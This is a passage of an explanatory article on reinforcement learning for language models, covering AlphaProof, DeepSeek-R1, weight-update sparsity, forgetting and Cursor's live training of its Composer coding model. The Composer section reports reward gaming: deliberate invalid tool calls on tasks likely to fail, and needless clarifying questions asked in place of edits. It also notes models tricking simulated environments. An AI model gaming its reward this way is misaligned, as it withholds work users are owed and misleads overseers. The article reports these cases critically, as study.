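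2. Lean rejects any variant that isn't a valid statement in its language. Promising variants, such as those that closely resemble the target, become starting points for more, in up to 15 rounds. The result is hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.
3. The training program copies the general network's weights into a specialist network. It then runs the usual reinforcement learning loop on the target and its variants, using successful proofs and disproofs for gradient updates. It gives priority to new problems and to those that the specialist solves only some of the time.
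4. The search keeps returning to the target with the updated weights. Once it finds a proof, the program stops working on that target and its variants. Lean checks the finished proof.

The gradient updates change the specialist's weights but not its architecture or search code. Engineers designed the procedure in advance, and AlphaProof doesn't rewrite any part of it. Each specialist starts from the general network, and Hubert and colleagues do not describe feeding the specialist's improvements back into it. By contrast, the weights of Cursor's coding model, Composer, keep changing over a stream of users' tasks.

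The researchers tested AlphaProof on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The Olympiad problems did not include geometry. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
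| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training and search | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training and search | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With the most training, AlphaProof solved 14.6 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems and 16.7 points more of the Putnam problems than with 12 hours of search. But it also used 1,000 times as much computing, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the weights. Going from two minutes of search to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 and 11.5 points. If each doubling of search kept adding the same number of points, a further factor of 1,000 would add about 12 and 14. The gains from search could well shrink before then, and Hubert and colleagues argue that further training often solves problems that more search would not. A comparison with equal computing would test that claim better.

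In the benchmark runs, AlphaProof trained on variants of many target problems at the same time, so practice for one target may have helped with another. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of training on a single problem. With the most training, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6 per cent of those in algebra, but only 20.3 per cent of those in combinatorics.

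### The 2024 Olympiad

Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof's main training before the organisers released the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some required finding an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, and proving it correct. For these, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones by disproving them. Within ten minutes of search per candidate, it disproved 99 per cent of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98 per cent to the second, but only 7 per cent to the sixth.

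AlphaProof then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time training, far longer than the contest allows. One of them was the sixth problem, the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

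### When no proof checker is available

Lean gives AlphaProof a reliable reward even for problems without a supplied solution. Hubert and colleagues contrast AlphaProof with two test-time training methods, published in 2025, that get their reward from other sources. LADDER, by Simonds and Yoshiyama, generates simpler variants of an integral, much as AlphaProof generates variants of a problem, and checks the answers numerically. TTRL, by Zuo and colleagues, trains a language model on mathematical questions without known answers and uses agreement among the model's own answers as the reward.

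Suppose the model answers a question ten times, giving 12 in six of the answers and 15 in the other four. The training program treats the majority answer as correct, so each 12 gets a reward of 1 and each 15 gets 0. With the average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, the advantage is 0.4 for each 12 and −0.6 for each 15. The update makes 12 more likely whether or not it is correct.

This can reduce the errors of a model that usually finds the right answer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, the same updates reinforce the error, and the rising agreement looks like progress. AlphaProof can also train for days without solving its target problem, but Lean rejects false proofs, so the training never rewards them.

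## Reasoning language models: what reinforcement learning changes in the weights

AlphaProof trains on formal proofs, in which Lean can check every step. Most language models reason in ordinary prose, and no program can check each step of such reasoning with the same certainty. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* therefore checks only the result. The training program compares the model's final answer to a maths question with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and turns the outcome into a reward.

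Reinforcement learning starts from a model pretrained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This model can already solve some problems some of the time, so it is hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. To find out, researchers have compared the model's weights, and the problems it can solve, before and after reinforcement learning.

### Learning from a group of answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early, well-documented case in which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A rule-based program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following this format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. The researchers did not use a second neural network to assign rewards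 because they had found that models learn to exploit such a network's errors during long training.

At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training program then compared each answer's reward with the average reward for that question. Suppose there are four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, and subtracting it gives advantages of +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The policy-gradient rule makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

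DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example this is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The division gives extra weight to rare outcomes. A single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, but when eight of the 16 are right, each right answer gets 1. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, the method needs no critic network.

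All the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer share one advantage. If an answer contains a mistake but still reaches the correct result, the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest. Over many answers, steps that usually lead to correct results should be reinforced more than steps that don't.

The method also depends on the model succeeding occasionally. If it has a 1 per cent chance of solving a question, all 16 answers will be wrong about 85 per cent of the time, and the correctness reward will then have no effect. Most of the learning comes from questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

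Training ran for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Longer reasoning probably led to correct answers more often, so training reinforced it.

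The reward did not constrain other features of the text, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese with English. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, the researchers added training on example answers, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models trained to score helpfulness and safety. The language reward made the model slightly less accurate. The researchers used the helpfulness reward models only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without these additions, so it is the better case for studying the effects of verifiable rewards alone.

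### How many weights change

Such a large gain in accuracy can come from changing a minority of the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it had updated only about 5 to 30 per cent of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0 per cent of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers token by token, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

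A similar share of the weights changed in nearly every layer, except in the small components that rescale numbers between layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. One of the resulting models scored 72.2 per cent on a set of 500 maths problems, against 69.8 per cent for the model with all weights trainable. In both repeat runs, over 90 per cent of the final weights matched those from the original run to within 0.00001. Changing the other weights was evidently unnecessary, although the researchers had to complete a full training run to identify them.

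The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the source of the training answers than on the use of reinforcement learning. When a model received supervised training on its own correct answers, about 90 per cent of its weights stayed the same. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When those answers were unlike the model's own, less than 8 per cent of its weights stayed the same. A model already gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so learning from them requires smaller changes.

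In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned how the earlier study had counted changes. That study treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counted as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as changed if its stored value was different. On this measure, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and supervised training left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged. The table gives some of their results.

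| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, maths | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning, maths | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, long run on mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% |

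The two 14-billion-weight models make the fairest comparison, because they started from the same weights and reached similar maths scores. The long run on mixed tasks changed far more of the network than most of the other runs did, so reinforcement learning does not always change only a small share of the weights.

### Changes too small to store

Part of the explanation is the number format. Language models usually compute with weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The closest values to 1.0 that it can store are about 0.9961 and 1.0078, so if an update adds 0.001 to a weight of 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0. Near 0.01, the storable values are only about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.01 moves it up by about 16 storable values.

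The training program normally also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes add up. After four additions of 0.001, the weight of 1.0 has become 1.004 in this copy. This rounds up to 1.0078 in the 16-bit version, so the 16-bit weight stays at 1.0 for the first three additions and jumps to 1.0078 at the fourth.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect at every step in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights did not change between steps. Rounding removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. With a typical learning rate for this kind of training, each weight moves by about 0.000003 per step, so a single step changes the 16-bit value only of weights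 smaller than about 0.0008. A weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a study of how to send updated weights between computers, likewise describes 32-bit updates that change nearly every weight, while about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stay the same. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated training entirely in 32-bit numbers in *RL's Razor*, the model performed equally well, but practically all its weights changed. Most of the apparent sparsity also disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

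Reinforcement learning therefore changes most of a language model's weights, but only very slightly, and many of the changes never grow large enough to affect the 16-bit network that generates the answers. Supervised training usually makes larger changes, so fewer of them disappear in rounding.

### Where the changes fall

Rounding doesn't explain why the updates are small, or whether training favours particular weights. Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation in three steps. Because the model learns from its own answers, each update can change its behaviour only slightly. The structure of the pretrained network then directs the update towards weights that can change without disturbing much of what the network already does. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes, which makes the updates look more selective than they are.

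They support this account with five models trained from the same starting weights on different data and with different algorithms. In one block of the network, about 58 per cent of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, against about 43 per cent if the changes had fallen at random. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows and columns, and the stripes appeared early in training.

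Zhu and colleagues then looked at what they call principal weights, which contribute most to the main patterns in a layer's weight matrix. Compared with chance, reinforcement learning visibly changed fewer of the principal weights and more of the weights closest to zero. But rounding would produce some of this pattern by itself, because the same small change is more likely to register in a small weight than in a large one.

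To test whether the pretrained structure directs the updates, the researchers rearranged the weights in selected layers without changing the network's outputs. After further training, the changes in those layers overlapped with those in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers remained high. The location of the changes therefore depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. However, the test can't fully separate this effect from that of rounding, because rearranging the weights also changes which positions hold small values.

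A further experiment froze different sets of weights in different training runs. Training only the principal weights gave the worst results. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70 per cent of the total, closely followed the course of ordinary training and reached a similar accuracy. The choice of which weights to train therefore affects learning, though the reason is still uncertain.

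### Explanations from 2026

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a simpler way to predict which weights matter. For each weight, they calculate how sensitive the model's own answers are to it:

F = average of (gradient of log-probability of the answer)²

This number, called the Fisher information (F), does not depend on the reward. They prove that the average gradient for a weight is at most √F times the standard deviation of the rewards. If one answer in four is right, the standard deviation is 0.43. If F is 0.0001, the gradient can't exceed 0.43 × 0.01 = 0.0043, whatever the question is about.

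A weight can have a low F even if it strongly affects what happens inside the network. Suppose the text so far is "She drank a cup of", and the likely next words are "tea" and "coffee". Changing one weight might raise the logits for both words by the same amount. The probabilities would then hardly change, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Zhang and colleagues find that many weights affect the likely next words in similar ways, which keeps F low when the model trains on its own answers.

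To test the prediction, the researchers measured F in a model with 1.7 billion weights before any reinforcement learning. The top 1 per cent of weights by F included 47 per cent of those with the largest gradients. They then trained only the weights with the highest F. Training 0.1 per cent of the weights gave 85 per cent of the improvement from full training, and training 5 per cent gave almost 99 per cent. Unlike in the 2025 experiment on small subnetworks, they chose the weights before training. This is good evidence that training a small part of the network can be enough, but training other small parts might also work, so the result doesn't show that these particular weights hold the new skill.

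How many weights change also depends on the optimizer, the formula that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language-model training uses AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight so that even weights with tiny gradients move noticeably. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate. In an 8-billion-weight model, the share of changed weights fell from about 9 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, while the average score on maths and science tests was 70.0 per cent, against 69.5 with AdamW. They counted changed weights using the fixed threshold of 0.00001 that Zhu and colleagues had criticised, and they accept that rounding hides small updates. Even so, the comparison shows that many of the changes AdamW makes contribute little to the improvement.

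The number of changed weights in a layer is also a poor measure of how much that layer contributes. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Freezing the middle or late layers during reinforcement learning removed most of the improvement, while freezing the early layers had much less effect. They also transplanted the trained middle and late layers into models that had received only supervised training, and these models improved. These results may not hold for text-only models.

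### New abilities or greater reliability?

A small change to the weights could still give a model abilities it didn't have before. Whether reinforcement learning does so has been in dispute since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they came from. They gave both many attempts at each problem and used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

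pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 11 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, for an average of 96 per cent. The trained model still solves only A, so its average is 50 per cent.

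Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Across checkpoints from a training run, accuracy on single attempts rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

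A model that makes many attempts at a problem is more likely to guess a numerical answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school maths problems, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems that the base model had solved, and for 23 of the 25 that the trained model had solved. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on that set. They are also unlikely in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

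The base models already gave a reasonable probability to most of the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce and sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, they found that training a model on a stronger model's answers could widen that range. This makes sense given the update rule, because a stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one would almost never sample.

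Others argue that such results reflect how models are trained rather than a limit of reinforcement learning. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Their work is the source of the long run on mixed tasks in the table of weight changes. *The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues (2025), argues instead that training may not take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The question remained open when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its base.

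This could plausibly happen even though each update reinforces only answers that the model has sampled, because training on easier problems can make each step of a harder solution more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so a group of 16 answers will almost never contain a correct one. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 80 per cent, it will solve the hard problem on about a third of its attempts. AlphaProof's practice on easier variants of a problem relies on a similar effect.

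Another argument for scepticism is that the reward contains little information, but that doesn't rule out learning new skills. Mukherjee and colleagues note in their study of optimizers that marking an answer right or wrong provides only about one bit, while supervised training provides a target for every token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, and a list of which ones were correct would fit in less than a megabyte. But AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go after 4.9 million games, each with a single result, although the comparison isn't exact because its search also provided a target for every move.

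The experiments by Yue and colleagues are strong evidence about the models they tested, but those models were small by current standards and mostly trained on narrow sets of problems. The results don't establish what longer or more varied training can do. Solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts is also different in practice from solving it reliably, because the correct solution is useful only if someone can recognise it among 999 failures. That may be easy for coding problems with good tests, but for most questions a model that answers correctly the first time can do something its base model could not.

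### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, because the tasks share weights. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forgot under reinforcement learning and supervised training. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested the models on skills they had before this training. Reinforcement learning could improve performance on the new task while leaving the old skills nearly unchanged. Supervised training could reach similar performance on the new task, but it made the models worse at the old skills.

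The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. The researchers measured this by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. Sparse updates can't be the reason that reinforcement learning forgets less, because 32-bit training removed the sparsity without changing performance. Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that explanation in 2025.

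The image experiment shows why the two methods differ. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, it starts with a probability of 0.5 for "4", 0.3 for "2" and 0.2 for odd digits. In the researchers' idealised analysis, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and scales up the right ones in proportion, to 0.625 and 0.375. Supervised training might instead use "2" as the label for every even digit and push its probability to 1. Both networks now always answer this image correctly, but the second has moved further from its starting probabilities. One version of KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) under the new probabilities, is 0.22 for the first and 1.20 for the second.

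Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. To find out which difference reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on only their own correct answers. These models forgot roughly as little as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Models trained on other models' wrong answers as well as on correct ones forgot roughly as much as models trained with supervision. Using the model's own answers was therefore the important difference.

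Supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if its labels are chosen well. It did so in the image experiment, where the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the network least and trained on those. They have not tested the relationship between shift and forgetting in the largest models, and they don't yet know how a larger shift on one task damages the others.

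### Longer reasoning with frozen weights

When people use a trained reasoning model, its weights are normally frozen and it gets no reward for its answers. It can still work on a problem for a long time. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an intermediate result in the third line can affect a calculation in the thirtieth. The Sokoban network kept an unfinished plan in its hidden state in much the same way, except that a language model's working is in text that people can read.

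DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to use this working space for checking its results and trying other approaches. Partway through training, for example, it stopped in the middle of solving an equation with nested square roots and began to go over the steps again. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in such passages at one point in training. The researchers had not given the model examples of this behaviour, but the pretraining text may well have contained some. Reinforcement learning could make such passages more frequent if answers that included them were more often correct.

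A model may thus make a mistake, find it and avoid it for the rest of the answer without any change to its weights. Sampling several answers can also improve accuracy with the same weights, though it uses more computation. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each AIME question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

None of this carries over to the next session by itself. A new conversation starts with a new context, so the model can repeat a mistake it corrected the day before. Shenfeld and colleagues describe today's models as "largely static once deployed". To keep a correction, either the program around the model has to save it and put it back into the context later, or the developer has to resume training, as Cursor does with its coding model Composer.

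## Cursor's Composer: a coding model that keeps being trained after release

Cursor is a program for writing software with an AI agent that reads the user's files, edits them and runs commands. The agent can use any of several language models, including one of Cursor's own, Composer. Most companies don't change a model's weights between releases, but Cursor kept training Composer while people were using it and released a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

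Composer had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning by then. For Composer 1.5, Cursor used more computing on training after pretraining than on pretraining itself. Most of this kind of training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing it. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks that might earn more reward there. Training on real sessions with real users avoids both problems.

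### The five-hour loop

Cursor published its method, real-time reinforcement learning, in March 2026, according to the course site Daily Dose of DS. One cycle runs as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and records how they respond to its work.
2. Software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cassano describes the signals as signs that a user was happy or sad about a response, and part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. Cursor keeps the full recipe secret.
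3. The training program uses the rewards to calculate a change for every weight, and writes the new values.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including its own coding test, CursorBench, to look for abilities that have got worse.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

Speed matters because the policy-gradient rule works best on data generated by the weights it is about to change. The Atari program could learn from frames up to a million steps old, but Jackson and colleagues want their data to come from the current checkpoint, or very nearly. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The drawback is that the training computers sit idle while users generate the next batch.

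Live training also gets less information from each task. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same problem 16 or 128 times, and the training program compares the attempts, but a real user's request gets only one. The group's average would then equal that attempt's reward, so the advantage in DeepSeek's method would always be zero. The training program needs some other baseline, and a bad reward may then reflect a hard request rather than a poor answer. Averaging over a very large batch reduces this noise.

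Cursor can't build a model from scratch this way, because people would stop using a bad model and it would get no feedback. Simulated training first has to make the model good enough to release. After release, its mistakes affect people's actual work.

Moving the new weights to the computers that answer users is hard because a full copy of Composer 2, with about a trillion weights, takes up roughly a terabyte. But as in the models that researchers measured in 2025 and 2026, many stored weights don't change from one step to the next, so it's enough to send the changes. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the changes may be about 20 times smaller than the full copy. Cursor also sends only the changes in real-time training.

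Composer's weights don't change within a cycle. If a user tells Composer that its edit broke the program, the complaint enters the context and can improve the next answer, as with any other language model. The complaint may also become part of a reward, which the training program combines with signals from a huge number of other sessions. Hours later, the user may get a slightly different model. Composer doesn't update its own weights or help decide whether to release the new ones.

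### What the A/B test measured

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often and that users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 per cent.

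If these are relative changes, the first two are small for any one user. For example, if 10 responses in 100 had previously led to a dissatisfied message, a drop of 3.13 per cent would leave about 9.7. Across Cursor's many users, that could still prevent a lot of frustration. But Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many updates separated the two versions.

The measures are also close to what the loop rewards. A user may keep an edit that contains a bug nobody has noticed yet, and a more agreeable answer may prevent a complaint without being more correct. The test is good evidence that the updates changed users' reactions as intended, but showing that the code was better would require a separate check, such as counting the faults found weeks later.

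### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also rewarded two behaviours that Cursor did not want. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so such an example could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

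The update rule can explain this even though a discarded example causes no update. Suppose the model makes either a serious attempt or a broken call, each with probability 0.50. If the serious attempt fails and gets an advantage of −1, an update like the one in the first section lowers its probability to about 0.38. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of a broken call rises to about 0.62 without any reward. On tasks where serious attempts usually succeed, the updates make broken calls less likely. Broken calls therefore become common on the tasks the model is likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this deliberately, but the same pattern could develop without any plan. They fixed it by including broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

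The second behaviour was harder to spot. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being good has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a question scores better even if the request was clear. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalised further questions, however many Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward function until the share was stable.

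Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring just gets a higher score, whereas real users object if their work isn't done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. Users who had to answer pointless questions were presumably annoyed, yet the reward kept favouring the questions until someone at Cursor looked at a chart. Live users provide evidence of a problem, but the developers still have to find it and correct the reward.

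### After the SpaceX purchase

It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that the purchase was completed in August 2026. By then, Cursor had dropped the model used in the A/B test. On 8 July, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that Cursor's documentation no longer covered Composer 1.5 or Composer 2, and that it listed the company's own models as Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, a joint model with SpaceX's AI division. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November but kept the agent program that had made it popular.

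Users' work has continued to influence later models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) mentions extra training on anonymised data from Cursor sessions. The newest of that data dated from June, about two months before the release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a conventional sequence in which the companies trained the model on curated data, then on example answers, then by reinforcement learning, before releasing it. It doesn't mention real-time training.

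The move to longer tasks may also make a five-hour cycle less practical. Cursor says that the reinforcement learning for the next model, Grok 4.7, ran longer and gave more weight to problems that take many hours. When Jackson and colleagues described the loop, users typically responded to an edit within an hour, but the researchers expected future agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because users would be judging finished work. Cassano also expected to lengthen the cycle eventually.

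### Context against weights: a controlled comparison

Cursor's A/B test compared versions of one model, so it can't show whether updating the weights was a better use of experience than keeping a record of it. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to fix reported faults in one code library (22 tasks), manage files through an application suite (21), take measurements in a simulated laboratory (22) and repair queries to a financial database (44). Tasks within an environment have a lot in common. For example, an agent that remembers how the database is organised should need less time on the next query.

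The agent worked through each environment's tasks in a random order, making 16 attempts at each new task. The researchers scored these attempts before they entered the context or produced a weight update. The agent could also learn from further attempts at the same task, but these were not scored. Any gain in the score therefore had to come from earlier tasks. In AlphaProof's test-time training, by contrast, the agent practises for the problem it is about to solve.

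For learning in context, the program kept complete records of past attempts and the environment's feedback, and put them before each new task. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more when the context was full. For learning in the weights, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a group average as the baseline, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and left the original network unchanged. The table shows the share of successful attempts, averaged over five task orders.

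| Method | Code library | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in context helped much more than reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the best of four ways of choosing which attempts to keep, but even the worst averaged 43.5 per cent. The benefit of also updating the weights is less certain. The score rose only about two points, from 49.4 to 51.6 per cent, each figure has a standard error of at least one point, and performance on the file tasks fell. Adding reinforcement learning helped more when the record was less selective and included failed attempts. The mean then rose from 43.5 to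 49.8 per cent, and scores improved in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

The kind of update also mattered. The researchers tried self-distillation, which trains the model to match a copy of itself that can see a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. Without past attempts in context, self-distillation lowered the mean to 27.1 per cent, mainly because success on the file tasks dropped from 57.7 to 44.8 per cent.

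### Why the agents skipped checks

With past attempts in context, agents searched the code less, looked up fewer instructions and finished sooner. This saved time when those attempts already contained the answer, but the agents also skipped steps they needed to repeat for each new task. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a query without first running one to see whether it worked.

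A record of a solved task shows a short route to an answer, and a model that imitates it may skip the checks as well as the exploration. Reinforcement learning can correct this because it rewards the outcome of attempts made with the record in the context. If a shortcut fails on the current task, the update makes the model less likely to take it. Agents that learned from both records and reinforcement learning still repeated few lookups, but they went back to testing queries and inspecting the results.

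In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people and request each roommate's share. An agent that only had past attempts in its context requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished without checking. An agent that had also been trained with reinforcement learning calculated the correct $29.75 and read back its three requests before finishing. Ten of 16 attempts succeeded with context alone, and all 16 succeeded with context and reinforcement learning. The amount was correct because of the arithmetic, and the check only confirmed that the requests had gone through. In another task, agents that tested their queries still failed because the grader required the rows in an order that the instructions hadn't specified.

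Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the additional checks caused the higher scores. They suggest experiments that force agents to check or prevent them from checking. The comparison also covers only one fairly small model, short series of tasks and particular training settings. A larger model might use its context more carefully, and a longer series would give weight updates more time to accumulate while the context filled up. The database environment had about twice as many tasks as any of the others, and it was the only one where reinforcement learning alone scored higher than putting past attempts in context, though only slightly.

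Mirtaheri and colleagues had an automatic grader and 16 attempts per task, whereas Cursor had users' reactions to a single attempt. Their agent also specialised in one environment, while Composer's updates combined experience from people working on unrelated projects. Details of one company's code would be little use to another, but a general habit such as running the tests after an edit could help both. Cursor was considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be more specialised, like Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent.

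### Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

Most developers freeze a model between releases, partly because new training can damage old skills. In the toy network from the first section, one update at situation A also shifted the value of situation B slightly. If training continued only at A until A's value reached a fixed target of 3.7, B's value would rise from 1 to 2.36, which would be an error if 1 was correct. Researchers call severe cases of this *catastrophic forgetting*. Mixing old tasks into the new training reduces the problem, but the developer then has to keep suitable examples of everything the model should still be able to do.

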